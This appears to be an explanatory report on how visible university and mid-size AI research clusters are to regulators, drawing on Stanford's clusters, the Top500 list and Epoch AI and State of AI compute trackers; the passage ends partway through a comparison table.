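# How visible are university and mid-size research computing clusters to regulators?

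## What is a mid-size research cluster, and why might a regulator want to know about it?

A research computing cluster is a set of servers at one site, connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single job. Universities, national laboratories and company research groups run these clusters for work ranging from climate simulation to genetics. Many newer clusters contain AI chips, which are processors designed or widely used for training and running neural networks. Most AI chips are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs).

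Technology companies now own far larger machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips. Companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Rules for advanced AI are mostly aimed at machines of that kind. A university cluster with a few hundred chips is too small for those rules to cover, and it is often missing from public lists. How much a government could find out about such clusters, and how useful that would be, are open questions.

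### One university cluster

Stanford University's Marlowe cluster is a well-documented example. It came online in autumn 2024 and was funded by the university, according to the record of its reference report, *Marlowe* (2025). *About Marlowe*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists 31 servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, 248 chips in all. Within a server, the chips exchange data over Nvidia's own links. Between servers, data travels at 400 gigabits per second over InfiniBand, a type of cluster network with very short delays. Stanford HAI's *Marlowe Tech Specs* also lists a second InfiniBand network for fast storage and two slower Ethernet networks, one of which connects to the campus and the outside world. The network between the servers makes them a cluster. Chips training one model together have to share results continually, and on a slow link they would spend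 much of their time waiting.

Researchers use these servers by submitting jobs to Slurm, a scheduling program that decides when and where each job runs. According to Stanford HAI's *SLURM on Marlowe*, Slurm rejects any job that does not name a valid project account. A job in the ordinary "batch" queue may use 16 servers for two days, while a "hero" job may use all 31 for 30 days. A third queue runs jobs on idle servers, but Slurm interrupts them as soon as a batch or hero job needs the space.

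More than 200 Stanford research groups have used the machine, and it had delivered 3 million GPU-hours by the end of August 2026 (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), according to Stanford HAI's *Events & Updates*. Its 248 chips would have supplied about 4.1 million GPU-hours if they had all run continuously since the first users arrived in October 2024, so jobs have used roughly three quarters of the available time.

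Even here, identifying "the owner" is not simple. The university paid for the machine, and HAI manages it with the research dean's office and the university's IT department. Stanford Research Computing staff operate it at SLAC, the national laboratory that Stanford runs for the US Department of Energy.

### Central machines and laboratory machines

A university-wide office runs Marlowe for researchers from all seven of Stanford's schools. Much campus computing starts instead when a professor buys servers with grant money.

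Individual professors and groups have bought the vast majority of the servers on Sherlock, Stanford's general-purpose research cluster. Stanford Research Computing's *Concepts* describes this arrangement, which universities call a "condo" model. A professor picks a configuration from a standard catalogue, and the central staff install and maintain it. The professor's team gets immediate and exclusive use of those servers. Other owners' jobs may run on them while they are idle, but the scheduler, Slurm, removes those jobs when the team wants the servers back. Owners get no administrator rights, cannot alter the hardware and cannot bypass the scheduler. The central office therefore knows exactly what hardware is in the cluster, even though the laboratories bought most of it. Stanford Research Computing's *Sherlock facts* (2026) lists 1,176 GPUs of 14 different models, 220 groups of owners and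 1,280 research groups with access.

Departments run clusters too. Stanford Computer Science combines servers from separate research groups into its SC cluster, which has one scheduler and is managed by the department's own IT staff. Each group keeps its own machines, and only its members and collaborators can use them, according to Stanford Computer Science's *Getting Started*. Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster* describes another cluster, with 40 H100s, that the same staff manage for researchers affiliated with HAI. Stanford therefore has at least four clusters and two sets of operators. A questionnaire sent to its central research computing office would cover Marlowe and Sherlock but might well miss the other two.

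Some laboratories keep their servers entirely to themselves, though the evidence about them is mostly indirect. The University of Kentucky's *Condo Model* presents the university's scheme as an incentive for faculty to pool their purchases instead of building their own systems, "which had been occurring previously and was problematic in several ways". Who paid for the chips matters less to anyone counting them than whether somebody outside the laboratory keeps a record of them. There is such a record for laboratory-owned servers in a condo cluster, but the only record of a rack in a laboratory's own machine room may be an invoice.

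### Measuring size

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second; a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸. Chips work much faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. Much scientific simulation needs 64 bits per number, but AI training mostly needs only 16 and sometimes only 8. One H100-equivalent is the peak 16-bit speed of an H100 chip, 989 trillion FLOP/s.

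An older chip counts as a fraction of an H100. ACCESS, a US programme that gives researchers time on shared machines, lists the peak speed of Nvidia's V100 as just over 125 trillion FLOP/s for AI work, about an eighth of an H100's. The Bridges-2 cluster in Pittsburgh has 264 V100s and 80 H100s, or about 113 H100-equivalents in total.

This conversion requires the number of chips of each model, and the headline speeds that institutions publish are a poor substitute. Purdue University's Rosen Center for Advanced Computing reports 10.7 petaflop/s for the 160 H100s in its Gautschi-AI system, and Stanford HAI reports 11.1 for the 248 in Marlowe. The two universities cannot be using the same measure, because the chips are the same model but the speeds work out at 67 trillion FLOP/s per chip for Gautschi-AI and 45 trillion for Marlowe. Both reported speeds are also far below the systems' 16-bit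 peaks, which for Marlowe is about 245 petaflop/s.

By contrast, Harvard's published peak seems too high for its hardware. Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* lists 1,144 GPUs of four models and a 16-bit peak of 1.8 exaflop/s. Dividing that peak by the H100's 989 trillion operations per second gives 1,820 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.6 per GPU, although none of the four models is faster than an H100 at ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The figure probably assumes "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips zeros and for which Nvidia advertises twice the speed. Pilz and colleagues use non-sparse figures throughout, and on that basis the Harvard cluster has about 900 H100-equivalents.

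The table lists these machines alongside others documented in the University of Tübingen's *System Architecture* (2024), the Texas A&M University System's *Hardware Specifications* and UChicago Computer Science's *AI Cluster* (2026). Conversions to H100-equivalents are approximate.

| Cluster | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Size class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAI Compute Cluster, Stanford | 40 H100 | 40 | small | Stanford Computer Science |
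| AI Cluster, Chicago | 92 A40, 52 L40S, 14 H100 | 50 | small | UChicago Computer Science |
| Ferranti, Tübingen | 120 H100 | 120 | mid-size | University of Tübingen |
| Gautschi-AI, Purdue | 160 H100 | 160 | mid-size | Rosen Center for Advanced Computing |
| Marlowe, Stanford | 248 H100 | 248 | mid-size | Stanford HAI |
| DeltaAI, Illinois | 456 H100 | 456 | mid-size | ACCESS |
| VISION, Texas A&M | 760 H200 | 760 | mid-size | Texas A&M University System |
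| Kempner AI Cluster, Harvard | 1,144 of four models | 900 | mid-size | Kempner Institute |
| Colossus, xAI (March 2025) | 200,000 H100 and H200 | 200,000 | large | Pilz and colleagues |

The mid-size class runs from about 60 to 2,000 H100-equivalents, and both ends come from existing lists. The slowest machine on the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers by a 64-bit test, currently reaches about 2.9 petaflop/s. Stanford HAI notes that Marlowe's 11.1 petaflop/s would have placed it 87th in the May 2024 ranking. Scaling Marlowe down in proportion suggests that about 64 H100s would be enough to enter the list today, which is roughly the lower end of the class.

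The upper limit of the mid-size range comes from Pilz and colleagues, who include a system in their dataset only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer when it began operating. Measured against Colossus in March 2025, that is 2,000 H100-equivalents. The threshold rises with leading performance, which has doubled every nine months. If that pace held, it would be more than 8,000 by October 2026. The fixed figure of 2,000 is a cautious convention, since many systems above it would now also be too small for a dataset that used this rule.

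### How much training such a machine can do

Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training one model. For a single cluster it follows from four quantities:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak computing speed that goes into the model's calculations. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and exchanging results, and they stop when something breaks.

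Take 256 H100s, the size to which Purdue can expand Gautschi-AI, and run them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

256 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Such a machine performs about 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, so it reaches 10²³ FLOP in about 11 days. European guidance uses that level as a marker of general-purpose AI models. The stricter rules for frontier AI start at 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union, which would take the same machine about three years, and at 10²⁶ FLOP in California, which would take it more than thirty.

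Forty per cent utilisation is a realistic assumption. Stanford HAI's *Training Brain-Scale Neural Networks on Marlowe* reports that the laboratory of the Stanford neuroscientist Dan Yamins reached 45% in a 24-hour test on 192 of Marlowe's H100s in February 2026. Stanford HAI's *First Hero Run Scheduled* (2026) announced the full run for 27 May. That run, which has since finished, reserved the same 192 chips for 30 days to train PSI-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that learns to predict how physical scenes change. If utilisation stayed at 45% throughout, the training took about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so a single university laboratory can evidently pass 10²³ FLOP on its own campus.

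Still, this is an unusual use of the machine. Thirty days on 192 chips is about 138,000 GPU-hours, less than 5% of what Marlowe had delivered by August. A cluster's size limits what one group could train there, but it is little guide to what the other 200 groups are doing.

Utilisation of 30% instead of 40% would cut the 90-day example to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and a team that trains partly in 8-bit arithmetic could exceed the estimate, because the H100's peak speed is twice as high in that format. Errors of that size do not change the overall range for mid-size clusters. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run on the whole machine yields about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP at the bottom of the class (60 H100-equivalents) and about 6.2 × 10²⁴ at the top (2,000), so the total falls between 10²³ and 10²⁵.

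### What "visible" can mean

An outsider might know that a machine exists, how large it is, who owns it, who uses it, or what job it is running. These are separate facts, and different people know them.

Public lists are a good source for which clusters exist and how large they are. The ACCESS catalogue of US research systems is unusually detailed, giving the chip models, number of servers, network and host institution. It does not show who is using a system such as DeltaAI at a given time, or for what. For a condo cluster such as Sherlock, the host's name only partly identifies the owners, because 220 groups own parts of it.

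The operator can see much more. Slurm's accounting records link each job to a project, a number of chips and a length of time. The records alone do not show what the program computed, and a protein simulation and a language model can leave similar entries. One job also need not correspond to one model. The largest batch job on Marlowe, 128 chips for two days, yields less than 10²² FLOP at 40% utilisation, but a team can save a partly trained model and continue in the next job. An operator who wanted to know a model's training compute would have to ask the researchers which entries belonged together and add them up.

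Some operators publish part of this by choice. Stanford HAI announces its largest runs with the professor's name, the number of chips and the dates. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute says its *DSI Cluster Impact* site will publish nightly figures on GPU-hours by research group, drawn from Slurm records. Small groups will be merged into "Other", and no individual will be named. The site had no data yet in the version consulted here.

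People can also learn about a machine from the jobs it has run. Pilz and colleagues used a dataset of notable AI models as one of their main sources for finding supercomputers, because developers sometimes disclose the hardware they used for a model. This method helps with famous models, but hardly at all with a laboratory that publishes little.

### Who would use the information

An AI regulator enforcing a compute threshold most needs to know which developer trained which model, and with how much compute. Cluster size is useful mainly as a filter. With a list of clusters and their capacity in H100-equivalents, the regulator could identify those able to cross a given threshold within a few months and ignore the rest. For frontier rules, this filter would exclude every individual mid-size cluster. It is harder to decide whether it should also exclude several mid-size clusters working together.

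Export-control offices, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security in the United States, restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to certain countries and buyers. They need to know who owns a chip and whether it is still where the seller sent it. They also care who uses it, because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, many supercomputers are available remotely and their location does not determine who benefits from them.

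Energy agencies have the weakest reason to look at individual clusters. Pilz and colleagues suggest that data on power needs can help governments plan electricity grids, and this is clearly true for Colossus, which draws 300 megawatts. At the same power per chip, a cluster of 2,000 chips would draw 3 megawatts, and Marlowe would draw less than half a megawatt. Sherlock, with 2,063 servers, uses about one megawatt. For clusters this small, a grid planner could work with a rough total for all campuses.

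Statistics agencies would also want totals, in their case by region and sector, so that a government can compare its universities' AI capacity with that of its companies or of other countries. They don't need to know what jobs the clusters run, and they could publish their results without naming any cluster. A sample might be enough if it were drawn from a sound list of institutions.

Inspectors under a future treaty that limited AI training would have the most demanding task. An agency that estimates national capacity can tolerate a few missing clusters, but an inspector has to consider that someone may have hidden them. Inspectors would need a nearly complete list of machines above some size and a way to check what those machines were running. The size cutoff would depend on how much someone could do with many small clusters at once.

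## What does the Top500 list show, and what does it leave out?

The Top500, the best-known public list of large computers, ranks the 500 fastest machines that its organisers know about. It has appeared every June and November since 1993. Listing is voluntary. To have a machine listed, its owner or manufacturer must run a test program on it and send in the result.

### How a machine gets on the list

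The test program is High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a very large set of simultaneous equations. The operator chooses the number of equations, *n*. Solving them takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and the machine's speed is that number divided by the time taken:

speed in FLOP/s ≈ ⅔*n*³ ÷ seconds

All the arithmetic must use 64-bit numbers. Larger problems give higher speeds, so TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends a problem that fills about 80% of the machine's memory.

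On a small cluster, the HPL calculation itself is short. Sixty H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 4.8 terabytes in total, enough for about 693,000 equations under the 80% rule. Solving them takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a machine at the current entry level would finish in about 80 seconds. Finding the best settings takes much longer, but some centres do this anyway. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) notes that centres may run HPL while checking a new machine and not submit the result.

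The TOP500 (2026) call for participation sets a deadline of 24 October for submissions to the November list and requires the machine to be in place by 1 November. The submitter states the manufacturer, the type of computer, the site, the location, the year of installation, the field of use, the number of processors and the memory. The machine must be able to solve a range of scientific problems and stay in service for an extended period, so a machine assembled just to run the HPL benchmark does not qualify. The organisers also want the list to reflect the market, so machines on a manufacturer's own premises may account for at most 5% of that manufacturer's installed performance.

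The organisers check entries fairly lightly. They compare submissions with other sources and draw a random sample of entries, for which they ask whoever supplied the information to put them in direct contact with the site. They use the sample to judge how reliable the list is as a whole, but they don't check most machines individually. According to TOP500's general description of the list, the organisers can also estimate a system's speed when they have no measurement, for example by using the result of the next smaller system. The operating company, Prometeus GmbH, can refuse or remove any entry without giving a reason.

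The call asks for the full name of the company or institution and has no option for anonymous sites, but the name on the list doesn't always identify the owner. The June 2026 data file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) gives the site of MAXIMUS-384, a machine in Buffalo, New York, as "Maximus", but the web address listed is that of Core42, a cloud company. The Next Platform took the owner to be Maximus, a contractor to the US government. A newer machine in the same city, Maximus-02, has Core42 as its site, so Core42 probably runs both. An export-control office that relied on the first entry's site name could have contacted the wrong company.

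### The November 2026 edition

The latest Top500 list came out on 16 November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026), the slowest machine on it reaches 2.857 petaflop/s, up from 2.662 in June, and all 500 together reach 19.57 exaflop/s. Of the 500 systems, 291 use accelerators, mostly GPUs. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) reports that the United States has 163 systems and China has 18.

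Only 27 systems on the list are new. TOP500's announcement (2026) calls this the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin"; The Next Platform had counted 45 a year earlier. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the fall to large AI companies buying up memory and other components. The organisers suggest that growth has moved to the very large AI data centres, few of which appear on the list.

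The entry level has risen slowly. It was 1.32 petaflop/s in November 2020, according to TOP500 (2020), and took six years to slightly more than double, while leading AI supercomputers have doubled their performance every nine months. This helps small machines stay listed, but they eventually drop off. A cluster that reached 2.7 petaflop/s would have qualified in June 2026 and missed the list in November without any change to its hardware. A machine's disappearance from the Top500 therefore doesn't mean that its owner has sold it or switched it off.

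Each entry also has a label for the type of owner. Of the 38 fastest machines in the June 2026 data, 18 are labelled research, 12 industry, 3 academic, 3 "others" and 2 vendor. The labels are applied too inconsistently to give a reliable count of university clusters. For example, the national computing centre in Bologna is labelled academic, but its counterpart in Barcelona is labelled research. MAXIMUS-384 is labelled industry, while Maximus-02 is labelled "others".

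A single system can also have more than one entry. The University of Bristol has separate entries for the two phases of its Isambard-AI system. Samsung lists a large H100 cluster, SSC-24, and an "SSC-24 Energy Module", which, judging by its name, is probably part of the same installation. Anyone adding up entries to estimate capacity would first have to check for overlaps like these.

### How many AI chips the entry level takes

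An H100 has a peak 64-bit speed of about 67 trillion FLOP/s. HPL typically achieves around 70% of the peak, so the number of H100s needed to enter the list is

2,857 trillion ÷ (67 trillion × 0.70) ≈ 61

These two figures probably also explain why Purdue and Stanford report such different speeds for the same chip. Purdue's speed matches the theoretical 64-bit peak, and Stanford's is close to what an H100 achieves on HPL.

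Machines on the list support the estimate of about 60 chips. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, ranked 445th in June 2026 with 3.046 petaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Its core count corresponds to 64 GH200 "superchips", each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation and achieves about 48 trillion FLOP/s. By the same method, Samsung's Energy Module has 80 H100s and also achieves about 48 trillion per chip. Larger machines tend to achieve less per chip. Microsoft's Eagle, with roughly 14,400 H100s, achieves about 39 trillion, and the least efficient of the large H100 machines about 37 trillion. A cautious range for the entry level is therefore 60 to 80 H100s.

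Many university clusters are well above that range. Tübingen's Ferranti has 120 H100s and could probably reach between 4 and 6 petaflop/s. Marlowe, with 248, would be far above the entry level. If a cluster of this size is missing from the list, it is because nobody submitted it. The 40-H100 cluster at Stanford is too small to make the list.

Operators may see little to gain from submitting. To run HPL at full scale, they have to take the whole machine away from its users for a while, which is especially awkward in a condo cluster such as Sherlock. Sherlock's mix of GPU models would also make a good result harder to get, because HPL works best when all the chips run at the same speed.

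The calculation changes with newer AI chips, because Nvidia has devoted more of each chip to the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. SoftBank's CHIE-4, a Japanese machine with about 4,090 of Nvidia's B200 chips, achieves 33 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s per chip. The later B300 has a 64-bit peak of only about 1.25 trillion FLOP/s, although both chips are more than twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The table shows how this affects the entry level, assuming that HPL achieves 70% of the B300's peak.

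| AI chip | 64-bit FLOP/s per chip on HPL | Chips needed for 2.857 petaflop/s | The same in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 47 trillion | about 60 | about 60 |
| B200 | 33 trillion | about 90 | about 200 |
| B300 | 0.9 trillion | about 3,300 | about 7,400 |

The B300 row is approximate because it leaves out the servers' ordinary processors, which could supply a similar amount of 64-bit speed and might halve the number of chips needed. Even with half as many chips, the cluster would be well above 2,000 H100-equivalents, the top of the mid-size class. A university could therefore own a B300 cluster with 30 times the AI capacity of the smallest listed H100 machine and still not qualify for the list.

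Software can make up for missing 64-bit hardware by building each 64-bit calculation out of many lower-precision ones. The Top500's rules do not accept this. Its call for participation excludes methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic using integers, and methods that find a rough solution in lower precision and then refine it. As universities replace their H100s with chips like the B300, more of their clusters will be missing from the list because they cannot qualify.

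A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows lower precision. LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place on the Top500, is 16 times as fast as SoftBank's CHIE-4 on ordinary HPL but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP (7.9 exaflop/s to 3.3), because it has no chips specialised for low-precision work. The HPL-MxP comparison is more useful to a regulator interested in AI training, but operators submit far fewer results for that benchmark.

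### Who stays off the list

The best-known American centre missing from the list is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. The Next Platform reported in November 2025 that NCSA boycotts the Top500. The boycott dates back to 2012, when NCSA kept its new Blue Waters machine off the list. Bill Kramer, a senior manager on the project, argued that HPL was a poor measure of how quickly a machine does real scientific work and that the ranking encouraged centres to buy the wrong hardware.

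NCSA is missing from the list, although its DeltaAI cluster has 456 GPUs of the H100 generation. DeltaAI would probably have ranked near Poland's Helios GPU, which has about 440 similar chips and placed 116th in June 2026. NCSA is open about the machine, whose entry in the ACCESS catalogue is more detailed than a Top500 entry would be.

China's absence is much larger, and the dates given for its withdrawal can be confusing because they refer to different events. Before LineShine, a Chinese machine last held first place in 2017. Chinese owners must have kept submitting machines after that, because the number of Chinese systems rose from 219 to 227 in the six months to November 2019, according to CDRinfo. In 2022, Chik reported in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that China still had more systems on the list than any other country, but that developers had not submitted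 the newest ones. China therefore seems to have stopped submitting its most powerful machines after 2017, and its total fell later as older systems dropped off without being replaced. The present total of 18 reflects years of few submissions and is a poor guide to how many large machines China has.

The reason seems to be political. A Chinese scientist involved in the Top500 told Chik that China had become reluctant to share information because of "trade frictions" with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* notes that the publishers of China's own ranking of its 100 fastest machines also withhold the exact specifications of the top machines, possibly to protect the companies that supply the hardware. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, has said that China has at least three machines between 1.3 and 1.7 exaflop/s and another at 2 exaflop/s,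 but nobody has confirmed this.

LineShine showed how large an unlisted machine can be. It entered the list in June 2026 in first place, at 2.198 exaflop/s, and the announcement by TOP500 (2026) describes it as previously unlisted. It stands at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, runs on Chinese processors without GPUs and draws about 42 megawatts. The data file gives 2025 as its year of installation, but no 2025 edition included it, possibly because it was not yet complete. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) cites early reports of a second construction phase between April and mid-June. Those reports also show that people can learn about a large machine from sources other than the list.

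It is too early to say that China has returned. The November announcement mentions no other big Chinese system. *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports one smaller newcomer, a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators. As recently as November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China no longer took part at all.

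The largest cloud and AI companies are mostly missing too. Among the 38 fastest machines in June 2026, Microsoft has one, Eagle, from 2023, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle and xAI have none. If xAI's Colossus, with the 200,000 chips it had in March 2025, matched Eagle's HPL speed per chip, it would reach about 7.8 exaflop/s. That is more than three times LineShine's speed and about 40% of the combined speed of the November list. HPL might run less efficiently on so many chips, but even at half that speed Colossus would rank first.

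Smaller cloud companies seem keener to take part. Nebius, Core42, Northern Data and India's Yotta all have machines among those 38. A good ranking may help a little-known company attract customers, while Amazon or Google hardly needs the publicity and may prefer not to show competitors what it has. As a result, a regulator can find it easier to see a medium-sized cloud company than a very large one. According to ITPro, the list's organisers cite an estimate that five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware traces that figure to the research group Epoch AI.

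The effect of government secrecy on the list is harder to assess. Some machines used for secret work do appear. El Capitan, in second place, belongs to the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Its predecessor Sierra was also listed, although CDRinfo describes it as a classified system. The submission form for HPCG, a related benchmark whose results appear alongside the Top500, includes "Classified" as a type of site. In these cases the government discloses the hardware but keeps the jobs secret. Some governments may also run machines whose existence they do not disclose, and because the list is voluntary, it can't be used to estimate how many.

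### What the list is good for

The Top500 is meant to provide "a reliable basis for tracking and detecting trends in high-performance computing", according to its call for participation, not a register of AI chips. It began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. The organisers compiled a second list later that year, found the comparison between the two useful and kept going. Using the same kind of test for more than 30 years helps them track trends, even if the test suits AI chips less and less. If they accepted emulated or low-precision results, a new machine's speed would no longer be comparable with that of one from 2010.

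The organisers also warn in their FAQ against treating an HPL result as a measure of a machine's total performance, and they advise readers to test their own programs. The Next Platform calls the Top500 "an important indicator and dataset" but stresses that it does not cover the whole market. The list is a good record of which public scientific machines governments in Europe, Japan and the United States have bought, and of how the technology has changed. Its long history also makes sudden changes easy to notice, such as the drop to 27 new systems.

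A regulator can also use individual entries, which usually give the site, the processor or GPU model, the year and the measured speed, and sometimes the power draw. As with KAIROS, a regulator can often work out the number of AI chips from the core count. An entry is good evidence that a particular machine exists and of roughly how large it is.

A missing entry is much weaker evidence, because the owner may have had no interest in submitting, object to the test, own the wrong kind of chip or want to keep the machine private. An agency that looked for mid-size clusters only in the Top500 would find KAIROS, which has 64 AI chips. But it would miss DeltaAI, which has seven times as many, if The Next Platform's account of NCSA's boycott is correct.

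## How much research capacity exists, and how much do public trackers catch?

The Top500 depends on owners to submit results. Other lists, made specifically for AI hardware, depend on people searching for machines. The research group Epoch AI has built two, and the investment firm Air Street publishes a third alongside its annual State of AI Report. All three record far more company hardware than the Top500 does, but like the Top500 they omit most mid-size research clusters, each for different reasons.

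### Epoch AI's first dataset

Pilz and colleagues, some of whom work at Epoch AI, found most of their machines by searching the web. They divided January 2019 to March 2025 into 12-day windows and ran nine searches in each, with terms such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster", keeping the first 10 to 30 results for each term. They also searched country by country for each year. The searches produced more than 20,000 web pages, and the researchers used a language model to extract the name and number of chips of any machine mentioned. After removing duplicates, they had about 2,500 possible machines, which they checked by hand.

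They added machines from other sources, including the Top500, a dataset of notable AI models, MLPerf benchmark results and a website that advertises GPUs for rent. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for machines in China and Hong Kong.

The dataset has 825 entries, and the analysis used 470 of them. The analysis excluded 113 machines that were only planned, 92 possible duplicates and 85 machines that were too small. It also excluded 36 entries that might cover several sites, 15 that were too uncertain and 14 for other reasons, such as chips that did not count as AI chips.

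To estimate the dataset's coverage, they compared their totals with outside estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made and how many each large company owned. They concluded that the dataset held 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage was highest for Nvidia's H100 and H200, at 20–37%, although the counts printed beside that range (830,000 chips out of 2.5 to 4.5 million) give 18–33%. Coverage of Google's own chips was below 4%. The dataset contained 43% of Meta's reported H100s and none of Apple's. It also included a matching machine for about half of the 25 largest known training runs.

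The outside estimates are rough. Many come from press reports, and the researchers warn that some contradict each other. Still, the differences between companies are too large for such errors to explain. Meta has published details of its large clusters, while Apple has said almost nothing about its own.

Pilz and colleagues think they covered government machines much better than company ones, because governments are more open about their projects. That is plausible for large national machines, but their definition excluded almost all mid-size university clusters.

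### The size cutoff

To be included, a cluster needed at least 1% of the leading machine's performance. In March 2025 that was 2,000 H100-equivalents, about eight times the size of Stanford's Marlowe. The threshold was below 1,000 until August 2024, but that was still too high to include Marlowe, DeltaAI or Tübingen's Ferranti.

Universities could meet the rule more easily in earlier years. In January 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. One per cent of that is 276 V100s, or about 35 H100-equivalents. A university cluster from 2019 could therefore be in the dataset while one from 2025 with 20 times its capacity was not. A count of university machines in the dataset over time would show a decline caused partly by the rule.

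The researchers found the 85 machines they rejected as too small while searching for large ones, so that count is not an estimate of how many small machines exist. A university that describes its cluster as "research computing" may not appear among the first 30 results for "AI supercomputer".

The rule makes little difference to total capacity, the study's main focus. A hundred clusters the size of Marlowe would have 24,800 H100s in total, about an eighth of what xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. But those hundred clusters matter a great deal to anyone counting the organisations that own a useful amount of AI hardware.

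### Epoch AI's current tracker

Epoch AI has since deprecated this dataset and directs users to a newer database of AI data centres. The newer database started with 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 it had 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the worldwide total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the latest estimate, 45% on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–78%.

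Epoch AI finds sites through news, company announcements and older databases, then studies satellite images and building permits. A modern AI data centre is recognisable from above by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Epoch AI uses the type of cooling unit and the number and size of its fans to estimate how much heat the building can remove, and from that how much power its computers can use. It then works out how many chips that power could run, based on the chips the owner was buying at the time. The researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit.

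None of these methods would work for 250 chips in a university machine room. Such a cluster may share its cooling, generators and power connection with the rest of the building, so a satellite image would show nothing unusual. Even a cluster of 2,000 H100s, at the top of the mid-size class, draws only about 3 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the total power capacity of 99 sites at 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 megawatts per site.

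Epoch AI's newer database focuses on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that the database misses many data centres below 100 megawatts and that these could together hold significant computing power. The database covers a much larger share of the world's AI capacity than the old dataset did, but it is even less useful for finding university clusters, because the old dataset included Top500 machines that met its cutoff.

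### The State of AI Compute Index

The third list, State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, has no such bias towards huge sites. It counts Nvidia data-centre GPUs by owner or operator, including companies, cloud providers and national computing centres. It separates running chips from those still being installed or only announced. The current edition gives figures as of 1 October 2026.

State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* gives a source for almost every figure. Most figures come from operators' own statements, the Top500, the European Union's supercomputing programme, company filings and the trade press. The compilers regard the figures for national machines as exact and those for large companies as best estimates. The sources vary a good deal in quality. The figure for xAI's Colossus 2 comes from a post by Elon Musk, and the one for Berzelius, a Swedish university machine, comes from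 an earlier edition of the same index. Tesla's figure of 66,000 is in H100-equivalents, although it appears in a count of actual chips.

The entries add up to about 485,000 working chips of Nvidia's "Hopper" generation, which includes the H100, the H200 and the GH200 superchip. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) had put the total at 460,904 in July. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia had made 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s by the end of 2024, so the index contains at most a fifth of them. About 64,000 of the index's Hopper chips, or 13%, belong to national and university machines.

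The index counts only Nvidia chips, so it leaves out several of the largest public machines. El Capitan and Frontier, in US government laboratories, use chips from AMD, and Aurora uses chips from Intel.

The tracker has no minimum size and lists an Australian machine with only 16 chips, but the only American university machines in it are Delta and DeltaAI, both at the University of Illinois. It omits Texas A&M's VISION, which has more chips than DeltaAI, as well as Marlowe, Harvard's Kempner cluster and Purdue's Gautschi-AI. The owners of all four publish their chip counts online, so secrecy doesn't explain the omissions. The compilers seem to have concentrated on national programmes and machines that made the news.

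### University clusters and the lists they appear on

The table shows 12 university machines of different sizes. The figures for Isambard-AI, Shaheen III and Berzelius come from the State of AI index, and those for Jetstream2 and Expanse come from the undated ACCESS catalogue. An A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, counts as just under a third of an H100. A dash means the machine's Top500 status is unconfirmed.

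| Cluster | AI chips | H100-equivalents | On the Top500 | In the State of AI index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol (UK) | 5,448 GH200 | 5,448 | yes | yes |
| Shaheen III, KAUST (Saudi Arabia) | 2,800 GH200 | 2,800 | yes | yes |
| VISION, Texas A&M (US) | 760 H200 | 760 | – | no |
| DeltaAI, Illinois (US) | 456 to 608 GH200 | 456 to 608 | no | yes |
| HiPerGator AI, Florida (US) | 1,120 A100 | 350 | yes, in 2023 | no |
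| Marlowe, Stanford (US) | 248 H100 | 248 | – | no |
| Berzelius, Linköping (Sweden) | 752 A100 | 240 | – | yes |
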